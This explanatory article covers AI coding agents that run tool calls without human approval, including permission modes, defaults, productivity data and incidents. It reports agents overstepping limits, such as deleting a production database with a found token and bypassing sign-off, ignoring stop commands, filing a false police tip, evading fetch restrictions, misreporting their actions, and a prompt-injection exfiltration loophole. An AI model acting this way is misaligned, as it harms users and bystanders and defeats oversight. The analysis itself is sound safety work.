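# Automatic tool execution with broad permissions in AI agents: speed and systemic risk

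## What does it mean to let an agent act without asking?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing actions and reading their results. Agents edit software, run commands, answer email, book travel and spend money. The model only produces text, so to act it writes a structured request called a tool call, such as "run this command" or "send this message". A separate program, called the harness, carries out the request. Claude Code (made by Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI), Cursor and Gemini CLI (Google) are harnesses for programming work.

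Automatic execution means running an agent's tool call without a person approving that call. A harness can show a person an approval prompt, check the call against fixed rules or with a second model, or run it without any check. Automatic execution avoids interrupting the person but removes one chance to catch a mistake. During 2026, it went from something users of coding agents had to turn on to the normal way of starting Claude Code.

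### One request, step by step

Suppose a programmer tells an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel line of work in Git, the system most programmers use to track changes to their code, and a busy project gathers dozens that nobody needs. Some exist only on the programmer's machine, and others are on a server the whole team shares. The request leaves unclear how old a branch must be to count as old, and whether the agent should also delete branches on the server.

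The harness passes the request to the model along with a description of the available tools. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent loop that follows. The model issues a tool call. The harness may ask the user to approve it, then runs it and returns the result to the model, which issues the next call. A session can repeat this cycle hundreds of times. Here the first call would probably list the branches with their dates, which changes nothing. The model then picks out eleven branches that nobody has touched for six months and proposes a command to delete them from the shared server. One of them might hold a colleague's unfinished work.

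That command could stop at any of five points:

1. The model may hesitate and ask which branches the user means. Nothing enforces this. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, treats a written instruction to the agent as a preference and a permission rule as a control.
2. The harness compares the command with its permission rules, which are standing instructions to allow, ask about or deny a class of actions. Deleting a branch on a server is technically a kind of "push", so a rule against pushes stops it here.
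3. If no rule settles the matter, the session's mode does. A person may have to answer an approval prompt, or a permission checker (a separate model that allows or blocks the call in the person's place) may decide, or the call may go straight through.
4. A sandbox, an enforced boundary on the files, networks and programs an agent can reach, may make the command fail as it runs. With the network closed off, it never gets to the server.
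5. The server may refuse. Teams can protect branches against deletion, and the agent may hold credentials that only let it read.

When the harness blocks an action, the model receives the block as a result and usually looks for another way. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops using its permission checker and goes back to asking the user for approval. If the deletion does go through, the user can still interrupt the agent, but Soldani warns that an interruption cannot undo an external action.

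### What the agent can reach, and who checks

The five points mix two settings that people often confuse. Reach is what an action can touch once it runs: which files, which networks, and which accounts the agent holds keys to. Checking is whether anyone looks at the action first. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* keeps them apart as a "sandbox mode" and an "approval policy", and users can set each without the other. All four combinations occur in practice:

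- Claude Code on a programmer's own laptop, asking before each command, has wide reach and a check. The deletion would work, since it runs with the programmer's own account and keys, but it waits for a yes.
- The same laptop with the prompts turned off gives wide reach and no check. The branches are gone moments after the model writes the command.
- Codex with a read-only sandbox and approvals switched on has narrow reach and a check. It can read the project's files, and it must ask before it edits anything, runs a command or uses the network.
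- Codex on an automated test server, read-only and set never to ask, has narrow reach and no check. It can report which branches look stale. It cannot delete them, and it interrupts nobody.

Who approves an agent's actions and what those actions can affect are separate questions that are easy to confuse. Soldani points out that a shell command the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can, so an approval prompt does not limit what an approved command can do. Letting a model answer the prompts, in turn, need not give the agent new powers. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the company's version "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the sandbox does not change.

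Some product settings turn off approval prompts and access limits together. In Codex, `--ask-for-approval never` removes the prompts but keeps the sandbox, while `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` (`--yolo` for short) removes both. Access to credentials matters as well as access to files. A programmer may run an agent inside a container, a sealed-off environment that protects the rest of the laptop, but leave valuable keys inside it. OpenAI warns that a malicious project can steal anything available in such a container, including Codex's own credentials. The cloud version of Codex reduces this risk by removing secrets before the agent starts work.

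### The modes in current products

Claude Code's Manual mode comes closest to asking each time. The agent reads files freely, but most edits, commands and network requests wait for a person's approval. Codex had a rough equivalent in its "untrusted" policy, which ran only known-safe read operations without asking. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* that OpenAI has since retired it. Even a product that asks often can run most tool calls without asking. Giri and Raina (2026) found in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, paused before 15.8% of tool calls in one week of interactive command-line sessions.

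A mode that accepts file edits automatically is one step looser. The user reviews the changes afterwards instead of approving them one at a time. In Claude Code, this mode also runs a fixed set of file commands without asking, including `rm`, which deletes files, as long as they stay inside the working folder. Deleting branches from a server would still require the user's approval.

Users can also write standing rules, or add them by clicking "don't ask again". OpenAI gives Codex users a similar choice between approving one action and approving that type of action for the session. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a narrow allow rule cannot override a broad deny rule. In its `dontAsk` mode, the harness denies any action that would otherwise have caused a prompt, so the agent can do little beyond basic reading and what the allow rules permit. This mode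 suits automated test runs, where nobody is there to answer.

In a model-checked mode, the harness sends the call to a permission checker. Anthropic calls its version auto mode, OpenAI has Auto-review and Kiro has "Approve for me". OpenClaw, an agent that also runs commands on its user's machine, has an `auto` setting that runs pre-approved commands, sends the rest to an automatic reviewer and asks a person when the reviewer cannot safely approve. Claude Code's checker checks most shell commands and network operations, but Codex's reviewer reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox. Anthropic's default rules block the deletion of a lasting resource that the agent did not create in that session and the user did not name, which would seem to cover the eleven branches.

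In a sandboxed mode, the agent can act without asking inside a set boundary but must ask before going outside it. The boundary can be tighter than users expect. For example, Codex's default sandbox makes the `.git` folder read-only. Git keeps its record of branches there, so the agent should have to ask before deleting even a local branch.

The last mode is bypass mode, in which the harness runs tool calls without prompting the user or having a model check them. Claude Code keeps a few safeguards in this mode. Deny rules still block calls, and explicit "ask" rules still prompt the user. An attempt to delete the whole disk or home folder also triggers a prompt, unless the user has switched that prompt off. Anthropic recommends the mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines. Soldani adds that helper agents inherit it from the session that starts them.

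### What runs by default

Most people never open the settings, so the default mode matters more than which other modes are available. The table describes Claude Code as of November 2026 and Codex as of September. The entries for Cursor and Gemini CLI come from Zhong and colleagues' comparison of six products.

| Product | Edits to project files | Actions that go further | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
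| Claude Code | Run without asking | A permission checker decides | Off unless the user turns it on |
| Codex | Run without asking | A person decides | On |
| Cursor | Run without asking | A person decides whether to rerun a command that failed in the sandbox | On |
| Gemini CLI | A person decides | Built-in rules sort shell commands | Off unless the user turns it on |

Anthropic makes several exceptions for Claude Code. Sessions start in Manual mode if an administrator has disabled auto mode, if the organisation uses the configuration for US health-privacy law, or if the model does not support auto mode. Scripted runs also start in Manual mode, and since nobody is present, the harness denies any call that would need approval. A project's own settings file cannot switch on auto or bypass mode, so downloading a project does not loosen the rules without the user noticing.

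For Codex, OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks. Users of the desktop app must enable Auto-review and full access in the settings before either appears in the menu. For the branch deletion, this default is more cautious than Claude Code's because a person sees the request. Inside the workspace, however, Codex runs routine commands that neither a person nor a model has checked, and the sandbox limits the damage. Claude Code by default has a model check most commands but does not sandbox them. OpenAI therefore relies mainly on limiting what the agent can reach, while Anthropic relies mainly on checking its commands. Ranking the products by how often they interrupt the user would not show this difference.

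### How the defaults changed

The first versions of these tools relied on per-action prompts. In the first half of 2025, Codex offered three presets, "suggest", "auto-edit" and "full-auto", which *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (Vaughan, 2026) maps onto the later pair of settings. Claude Code asked before every file write and shell command, and Anthropic still described this as the default in March 2026. Users could instead configure a sandbox or turn off the prompts with a bypass flag. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) called the sandbox safe but laborious to maintain, and the bypass flag unsafe in most situations. It also said that users are pushed toward these options by approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many prompts.

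Anthropic released auto mode in late March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented the feature as a middle path but still advised running it in isolated environments. OpenAI followed in April with Auto-review for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a third option for users who had previously chosen between frequent approvals and full access. In May, Anthropic opened auto mode to its Pro plan.

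Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced on 7 August that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Enterprise customers and those who use Claude through other cloud providers kept the old default at first, so that their administrators could review the change. On 28 September Anthropic extended the new default to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider. In an update on 22 October, it said that most other Claude apps would follow the next week on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Within seven months, auto mode had gone from a preview that Anthropic wanted kept in isolation to the default for ordinary users.

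Not every change loosened permissions. At the end of September Anthropic also let some scripted runs start in auto mode, but by mid-November it had put them back in Manual. OpenAI removed Codex's old `--full-auto` flag. According to Vaughan, the flag had never appeared in the tool's help text but had spread through scripts and automated jobs because it was the easiest way to make the agent just run. Amazon's Kiro added its model-checked option on 10 November.

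### How many users already skip the prompts

Many users had chosen to let agents act without asking before any default changed. In the August announcement, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, and that 62% of users have either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. Most of those rules were broad enough to permit nearly anything, for instance by approving every use of Python, in which an agent can write any program. The share was lower for Kiro, where Giri and Raina found that 13.4% of command-line sessions in their sample week began with `trust-all-tools` on.

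The 25% is the more informative of Anthropic's two headline numbers. The 62% includes everyone who has ever let a single harmless command through or worked without any prompts. The 25% counts sessions, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. It also combines work in sealed containers, where Anthropic endorses bypass mode, with work on laptops full of passwords. Anthropic published both figures as part of its case for the new default. Still, even if half of the sessions in the 25% ran in containers, one interactive session in eight would have had broad access and no check.

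Auto mode adds a check for these users, who previously had none, but for users who used to read and answer each prompt, it removes them from the decision. The new default reaches the second group more easily than the first. A mode chosen by a flag at launch overrides the built-in default, so people who habitually start Claude Code with `--dangerously-skip-permissions` are unaffected. Those who have saved another mode in their settings may see a single offer to switch, which they can decline.

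## How much time does automatic execution save?

An approval prompt delays the agent until a person notices the request, reads it and decides. The person then needs time to get back into what they were doing. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about their agents' permission requests. One said that prompts defeat the point of being faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

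### What the prompts cost

A simple formula gives the time a task takes:

T = W + k(d + r)

Here W is the time the agent spends working, k is the number of prompts, d is the average wait before a person notices a prompt, and r is the time they take to read and answer it. Suppose an agent has 60 minutes of work and stops for approval 30 times. Each time, a minute passes before anyone notices, and reading and answering the request takes 10 seconds. The prompts add 30 × 70 seconds, or 35 minutes, so the task takes 95 minutes.

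Thirty of those 35 minutes are spent waiting and five are spent reading. A programmer who watched the screen could cut the wait to almost zero and finish in about 65 minutes, but would get little else done. So people turn to other work and notice the prompts later. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents at once. The developers often start another agent while waiting for the first, then miss requests for input. One described returning to a session to find "it's stuck there", and another called the delay "wasting my agent's time".

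The formula leaves out the loss of concentration, which is hard to measure and slows the person's other work rather than the agent's task. Long and colleagues surveyed another 16 developers before an experiment. Fourteen found switching between sessions mentally taxing, and 15 had trouble reconstructing why an agent had made its decisions.

Teams can save most of the 35 minutes without removing human approval altogether. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a tool that the engineer Kai Zhou built at Nuro, a self-driving company, before auto mode existed. A small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and the tool sent anything sensitive to a person over Slack. In the invented example, that would leave three prompts and save 31.5 of the 35 minutes. Fixed rules can also remove some prompts. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes rules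 that let the company's own agents look up code changes and server status without asking.

Another approach is to shorten the wait. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that blinks when an agent needs an answer, and had the 16 developers work through two sets of six small tasks, one with the dashboard and one without. The developers completed 63% more tasks per minute with the dashboard. The tool also helped them plan the work, so only part of the gain came from faster answers.

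When the user is away, a single approval prompt can cause more delay than all the others combined. If an agent asks for approval at 10:30 p.m. and its user next looks at 7 a.m., the agent waits eight and a half hours. The delay in overnight work therefore depends mainly on whether the agent has to ask at all.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Reading time also limits how many agents a person can serve. If each of N agents raises λ prompts an hour, and each prompt takes r hours to read, the person spends Nλr hours of every hour reading prompts. That can't exceed the hour available:

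Nλr < 1

At 30 prompts an hour and 10 seconds each, one agent takes five minutes of the person's time every hour, so twelve agents would take the whole hour. Agents would start queuing well before that, because requests don't arrive evenly spaced. If the person needs 30 seconds per prompt because they first have to remember what the agent was working on, the maximum drops from twelve agents to four.

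In practice, people run fewer than twelve. Eight of the 14 developers Long and colleagues interviewed usually run three sessions at a time. The most that any of them had supervised at once was eight, except for one who could hand small, isolated jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. In the experiment, participants' peak number of agents in use averaged 2.31 with ordinary tools and 3.25 with the dashboard. Most participants were fairly new to running agents in parallel and had only six tasks to hand out, so these averages are not an upper limit on how many agents people can run.

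Still, removing approval prompts probably raises the limit by less than the formula suggests, because supervisors also have to clarify what they want, help agents that get stuck, and give new work to those that finish. A developer who runs five or six sessions reported "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". Zhou now uses auto mode for all his coding and usually has three or four sessions open, about as many as the developers in the interviews.

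### Measured gains

The best test would be to turn off permission prompts for a random half of a company's programmers and compare what the two halves finish. The published figures for time saved come from weaker comparisons.

The most relevant figure comes from Anthropic, which reports that, among Team and Enterprise customers, users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code, usually reviewed by a colleague before merging). Anthropic gives no study design, and the figure appears to compare people who chose auto mode with people who didn't. Programmers who hand long tasks to agents have the most reason to choose it and might well ship more in any mode, so the 25% does not isolate the effect of removing prompts. Vorwerck adds that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. This is better evidence that the prompts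 are gone, but it measures how long agents run rather than how much they get done.

Vorwerck's customer accounts are more concrete. Zhou once started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. At Gusto, a business software company, work that spans several code repositories used to stall on requests for folder access and now runs without those interruptions. Anthropic chose which customers to feature, and there is no comparison group, so the accounts don't measure how much faster anyone became. They do show that some work never starts if an agent has to keep asking for permission, which the formula doesn't account for. Zhou credits auto mode alone with making the overnight runs possible. Bypass mode would also have allowed them, but Nuro considered it too dangerous to permit, so auto mode's advantage there was that the company would accept it.

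*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), the strongest of the three studies, measures merged pull requests rather than time saved. It followed Microsoft engineers who began using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in early January 2026, and used the output of engineers who never adopted either tool to estimate what the adopters would have merged without one. Over almost four months, the adopters merged 24% more pull requests than that estimate (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain did not clearly fade. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened three months earlier and found no effect, as they should have.

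The study compares people who took up a tool with people who didn't, without accounting for permission settings. Its 24% is the gain from adopting a command-line agent, whereas Anthropic's 25% is a difference between users of the same agent, so the two figures don't confirm each other. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's own weeks with and without the tools. Engineers merged 15% more in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50% more when they used one on five or more. This comparison controls for lasting differences between people, but engineers may use agents most in weeks when the work suits them.

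*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) comes nearer to comparing closely and loosely supervised agents, with data on more than 100,000 developers. It distinguishes agents that work alongside a developer from agents that take a task and work alone until they finish. Five to seven months after adoption, the first kind had raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 109%. Agents working alone added commits equal to another 34% of the developer's original output. Removing permission prompts can't account for all of that 34%, since these agents also run on remote servers and open their own pull requests.

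### Costs to set against the saving

A permission checker brings back a little of the delay. In Anthropic's design, most calls sent to the checker get only a quick yes-or-no check, and edits inside the project skip it. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it warned that the mode might slightly affect speed and cost.

The checker also blocks some legitimate actions. Anthropic says that a false block usually leads to one retry, and in its first test the checker stopped 0.4% of legitimate actions. At that rate, an agent making 500 legitimate calls would have to retry about twice. False blocks can waste more time in a scripted run, where there is nobody to ask and three blocks in a row end the run. A few mistakes by the checker at 11 p.m. could stop work for the whole night.

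Repairs are rarer but take much longer. If an agent deletes a database and the team needs two working days, or 16 hours, to restore it, the repair cancels the savings from 27 tasks like the one in the example, at 35 minutes each. If only the person's reading time counts, at five minutes a task, the repair cancels the savings from 192 tasks. This calculation should include only accidents that a person would have stopped at the approval prompt.

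Some users make this trade-off case by case. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, normally uses auto mode, which he finds far faster than responding to prompts. When a session can change live infrastructure, he verifies each call by hand, because he weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake would be.

### The bottleneck moves to review

Reviewing what the agents produce takes up more of the saved time than anything else. People who stop approving actions may still check the work. In a survey that Salerno and colleagues ran after their interviews, 73.9% of 115 practitioners said that they manually review an agent's changes, and about half said that they check the result once the agent has finished. Long and colleagues cite estimates that agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a person concentrating reads 20 to 40. At those rates, a person would need between 35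 minutes and an hour and 40 minutes to read what an agent writes in ten minutes of steady work.

Gergely writes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that engineering directors began telling him in January 2026 that the bottleneck was moving from coding to review. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites earlier signs of this shift in data that Faros AI collected from 1,255 teams in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks. Their review time rose by 91%, and their average pull request more than doubled in size.

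The most detailed account, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026), covers 196,212 pull requests at a single software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author.

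As with the Microsoft study, these figures describe AI coding in general, not the removal of prompts, but the same mechanism should apply to anything that makes agents produce more. Suppose the task in the earlier example then waits four hours for review. Removing every prompt shortens the agent's part from 95 minutes to 60, but the whole process only from 335 minutes to 300, or by about a tenth. If the extra output adds 35 minutes to the wait for review, the whole process takes as long as it did with prompts.

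Demirer and colleagues found this kind of loss at each later stage of software production. Agents that work alongside a developer increased lines of code changed by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases to users by only 20%. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human work that follows it, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In their model, even unlimited automation of the early stages gives a limited gain in finished software.

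Reviewers under this pressure seem to behave much like people facing too many prompts. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 3.4 times as many developers agreed as disagreed that keeping up with reviews had been difficult, and developers linked the volume to shallow or missed reviews. One said of rushed colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". In data from He and colleagues, the share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote any comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed near half. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but roughly doubled the number they approved silently.

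The share of changes that the company had to reverse did not jump, which is evidence against a collapse in quality. He et al. point out that this measure misses defects, outages and code that has become harder to maintain. By the end of the study, 84% of pull requests received an automated review, and about a third received no human review. The company had also begun to let its AI review system approve some pull requests. If a team also runs its agents without permission prompts, no person approves either the agents' actions or the resulting code for those changes.

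## What goes wrong when agents have broad permissions?

When Anthropic designed auto mode, it listed four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may do more than the user asked, misjudge what an action will affect, follow instructions that an attacker has planted, or pursue an aim of its own. Real accidents often have more than one of these causes.

### Four causes

An agent overreaches when it acts beyond what the user authorised. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a journalist who asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites, to find cheap eggs nearby. The agent bought a dozen on Instacart for about $31 and charged his card. In a programming example from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens (strings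 that work like passwords for programs). Anthropic calls this kind of behaviour tricky to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving.

An agent makes an honest mistake when it is wrong about what its action will affect. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that tried to delete a file named "~". In a command shell, an unescaped tilde stands for the user's home folder, so the command deleted the home folder instead. At Anthropic, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a shared computing cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Telling an agent to stay within the request does little to prevent such errors, because the agent is already trying to carry out the request.

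Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an agent reads. Claude's ordinary chat can draw on memories of a user's past conversations and open web pages. A hostile page could contain instructions to add those memories to a web address and visit it, which would send them to the attacker. To prevent this, Anthropic let the tool open only addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned. But in July 2026, Willison (2026) reported on his blog that Ayush Paul had found a loophole. The tool could also follow links embedded in pages, so a hostile page could still get data out.

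There is much less evidence for the fourth cause, a model with an aim of its own. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was not seeing this in practice. Its alignment researchers have published case studies of agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript, and Anthropic gives protecting another model as one example of such an aim. The case studies are meant to help developers measure this behaviour, but they don't show how often it occurs in ordinary work.

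It can also be hard to tell whether a model is pursuing its own aim or recklessly pursuing the one it was given. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a July case in which several models, including Mythos 5, gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, the test environment was still connected to the internet. In a later assessment, Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned but said the models pursued nothing beyond the exercises they had been given and in some cases tried to stop the task. Mythos 5 still attacked when Anthropic's researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real. These incidents look more like severe overreach than the fourth cause.

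### How a wrong proposal becomes a loss

The unwanted eggs cost the journalist $31 because Operator had a payment card and could use it without his approval. He would have declined the order if he had been asked to approve it, and the purchase would have failed if the agent had had no card.

Broad permissions make each cause worse. An agent that overreaches can use any credentials it finds, such as a saved payment card or a forgotten access token. The damage from an honest mistake depends on what the account can reach, so an attempt to delete one file can destroy a home folder. An attacker who succeeds with prompt injection gains every power the agent has. If a model had an aim of its own, written instructions would offer little protection, so its permissions would be the main limit on the damage.

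Wang and colleagues examined this on a larger scale, using 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures. They separated the 453 in which a person took part in each step from the 242 in which the agent led the work. All 12 of their failure types appeared in both groups, but the groups differed in what people could still do about a failure. Wang and colleagues conclude that the same model can fail differently on the same task depending on how much it does before a person is next involved. In one of the agent-led incidents, Amazon's Kiro agent was fixing a bug with an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems and took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours, cutting off people who had never used the agent.

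### PocketOS: a database gone in nine seconds

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. Production is the live system that customers use, as opposed to staging, a copy where programmers try out changes. The company's founder, Crane, gives the sequence in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*:

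1. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It went looking for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
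4. It sent Railway a single deletion request. Railway's tokens worked for every operation, and its system asked for no confirmation.
5. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume itself, so the deletion destroyed them as well.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The most recent backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old, so he spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. PocketOS eventually got its data back, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*.

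Deleting the volume was overreach, but it may also have been an honest mistake. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. It also quoted a written rule against destructive commands that it had broken. The Verge rightly advises caution about details from the chatbot. A model writes such an explanation after the event, in answer to a question, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

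The token was the clearest case of excess permission. If it had covered only web domains, as PocketOS assumed, Railway would have refused the request. The agent could also read a file it did not need for the task.

Crane doesn't say which approval setting was on, so it is unclear whether an approval prompt would have appeared. Under Cursor's default settings, one would have appeared only if the sandbox had blocked the request to Railway. Anyone reading the command would have seen `volumeDelete`, but the command didn't show that the volume held live data.

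### OpenClaw: an inbox deletion that would not stop

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent began mass-deleting a Gmail inbox and continued despite repeated commands to stop. Wang and colleagues use the case to illustrate a failed intervention, in which the user notices the problem and tries to act but does not regain control.

In this case, the permission to delete mail in bulk was too broad, since an agent can do much of the work of sorting an inbox by reading and labelling messages. The agent was already deleting many messages when the user objected, so it does not seem to have waited for approval before each deletion.

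An approval prompt before each batch would have held back the deletions, but a stop command sent as a chat message works only if the model follows it, and models do not follow instructions reliably. Of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 38 involved an agent that ignored an instruction. In 28, the agent lost the instruction when the harness condensed a long session to fit the model's working memory.

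### Anthropic's October report: a false murder tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several kinds of action that Claude models took on real websites and servers. The best-documented case began with a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out.

At about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about a real unsolved murder, with a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying anything or making destructive submissions. They did not prohibit submitting forms. The model filled in the form as a witness and wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching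 the description in the area", although the page contained no description of a suspect.

The police system's notification email went to spam, so nobody investigated the tip. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the event. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

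The model could have read live websites without permission to submit forms to them. The test ran automatically, so there was probably nobody to answer a permission prompt even if the harness had raised one. The only remaining safeguard was the written instructions, which had a gap. Closing the gap might not have been enough, because in a separate incident described in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026), the model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

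Technical restrictions did not always work either. Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool, and it bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact. It has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches this behaviour.

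### What 290 public reports contain

To look for patterns, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, the public pages where users report software problems, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

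The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to define their categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290. The researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed the rest and refined the definitions. They counted 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits in which someone demonstrated an attack, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated impact.

The damage figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits, about a quarter of which are demonstrations. Unwanted writes, such as replacing a source file with a stub, made up 44%, deletions 39% and leaked secrets 17%. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project folder to system files, personal files or stored secrets. This matters for any permission mode that treats the project folder as a natural boundary.

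Of the cases where the report showed whether the user could recover, 40% were unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to fix and 31% were easy to fix. Agents seldom alerted the user. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in another 11% it gave a false account of events. The researchers also built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

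All 290 reports count towards the causes, and one report can have several:

| Source of the failure | Reports | Main forms |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instructions not followed (56), prompt injection (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Safeguard failed (147), fixed policy did not suit the task (130) |
| User | 105 | Approved everything automatically (80), prompt did not show the command's effect (31) |

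Prompt injection appears in only 7% of the reports, far less often than ordinary wrong actions. The researchers have no category for a model with an aim of its own. The harness figure covers reports in which a safeguard existed but did not prevent the problem. In one example, an agent that could not read a file with one tool read it through the shell. Only 80 reports involved a user who had automatically approved everything, so turning off approval prompts is far from the only way accidents happen.

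### Why the reports do not give a rate

Calculating an incident rate requires the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong as well as the number that failed. If agents had run a hypothetical million sessions in the period, 158 incidents would mean about one in 6,300 sessions. With a hypothetical billion, the rate would be about one in 6.3 million. The 290 reports are consistent with either total. The 97 reports about Claude Code and 37 about Cursor also don't show that Claude Code is more dangerous, since it may have more users or users who file more reports.

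People also report some failures more readily than others. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for failures and sorted them into 23 categories. Then 73 experienced users read written examples and said which failures they had met themselves. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had essentially no correlation with how many users had experienced it (0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement). Only 14 to 17 users rated each category, so the estimates are rough, but there is no sign that the posts reflect users' experience.

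The same users considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice. Only one of 14 said an agent had exposed their information, and five of 17 had seen an agent bypass a security control. Such failures may be rare, or people may seldom see them, in which case public collections would undercount some of the worst damage.

The most common complaint in the Reddit posts, with 15.4% of the failures found, was an agent that kept running without making progress, a problem the four causes leave out. A Cursor user reported that an agent "apologized 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times". Each step in such a loop may be harmless, but the loop uses time and money, and without approval prompts the user has fewer chances to notice it.

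### How often agents overreach in tests

A controlled test can measure how often agents overreach because the researchers know how many times they ran each task. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, using 286 tasks built from 44 documented cases of overreach. The tasks cover areas such as office work, travel, finance and software. Each has an instruction, criteria for completing it and a list of actions that the user did not authorise. In one, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. Posting a reply from the user's account counts as overreach, even if the agent also finds the right fix.

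The researchers ran every task with four models, at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses, making 6,864 runs in total. Nothing in the test environment blocked the unauthorised actions, much as in bypass mode. The agent could always finish the task properly, and it could message a simulated user. A language model judged each run. On a sample of 100, its verdicts on overreach matched a person's 97% of the time.

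Agents overreached in 19.2% of runs. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3 at high effort in the same harness. Averages by model ranged from 15.4% to 23.7%, while averages by harness differed by less than two percentage points. Overall, the rates at low effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%) were not significantly different (p = 0.77). Agents also overreached in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task.

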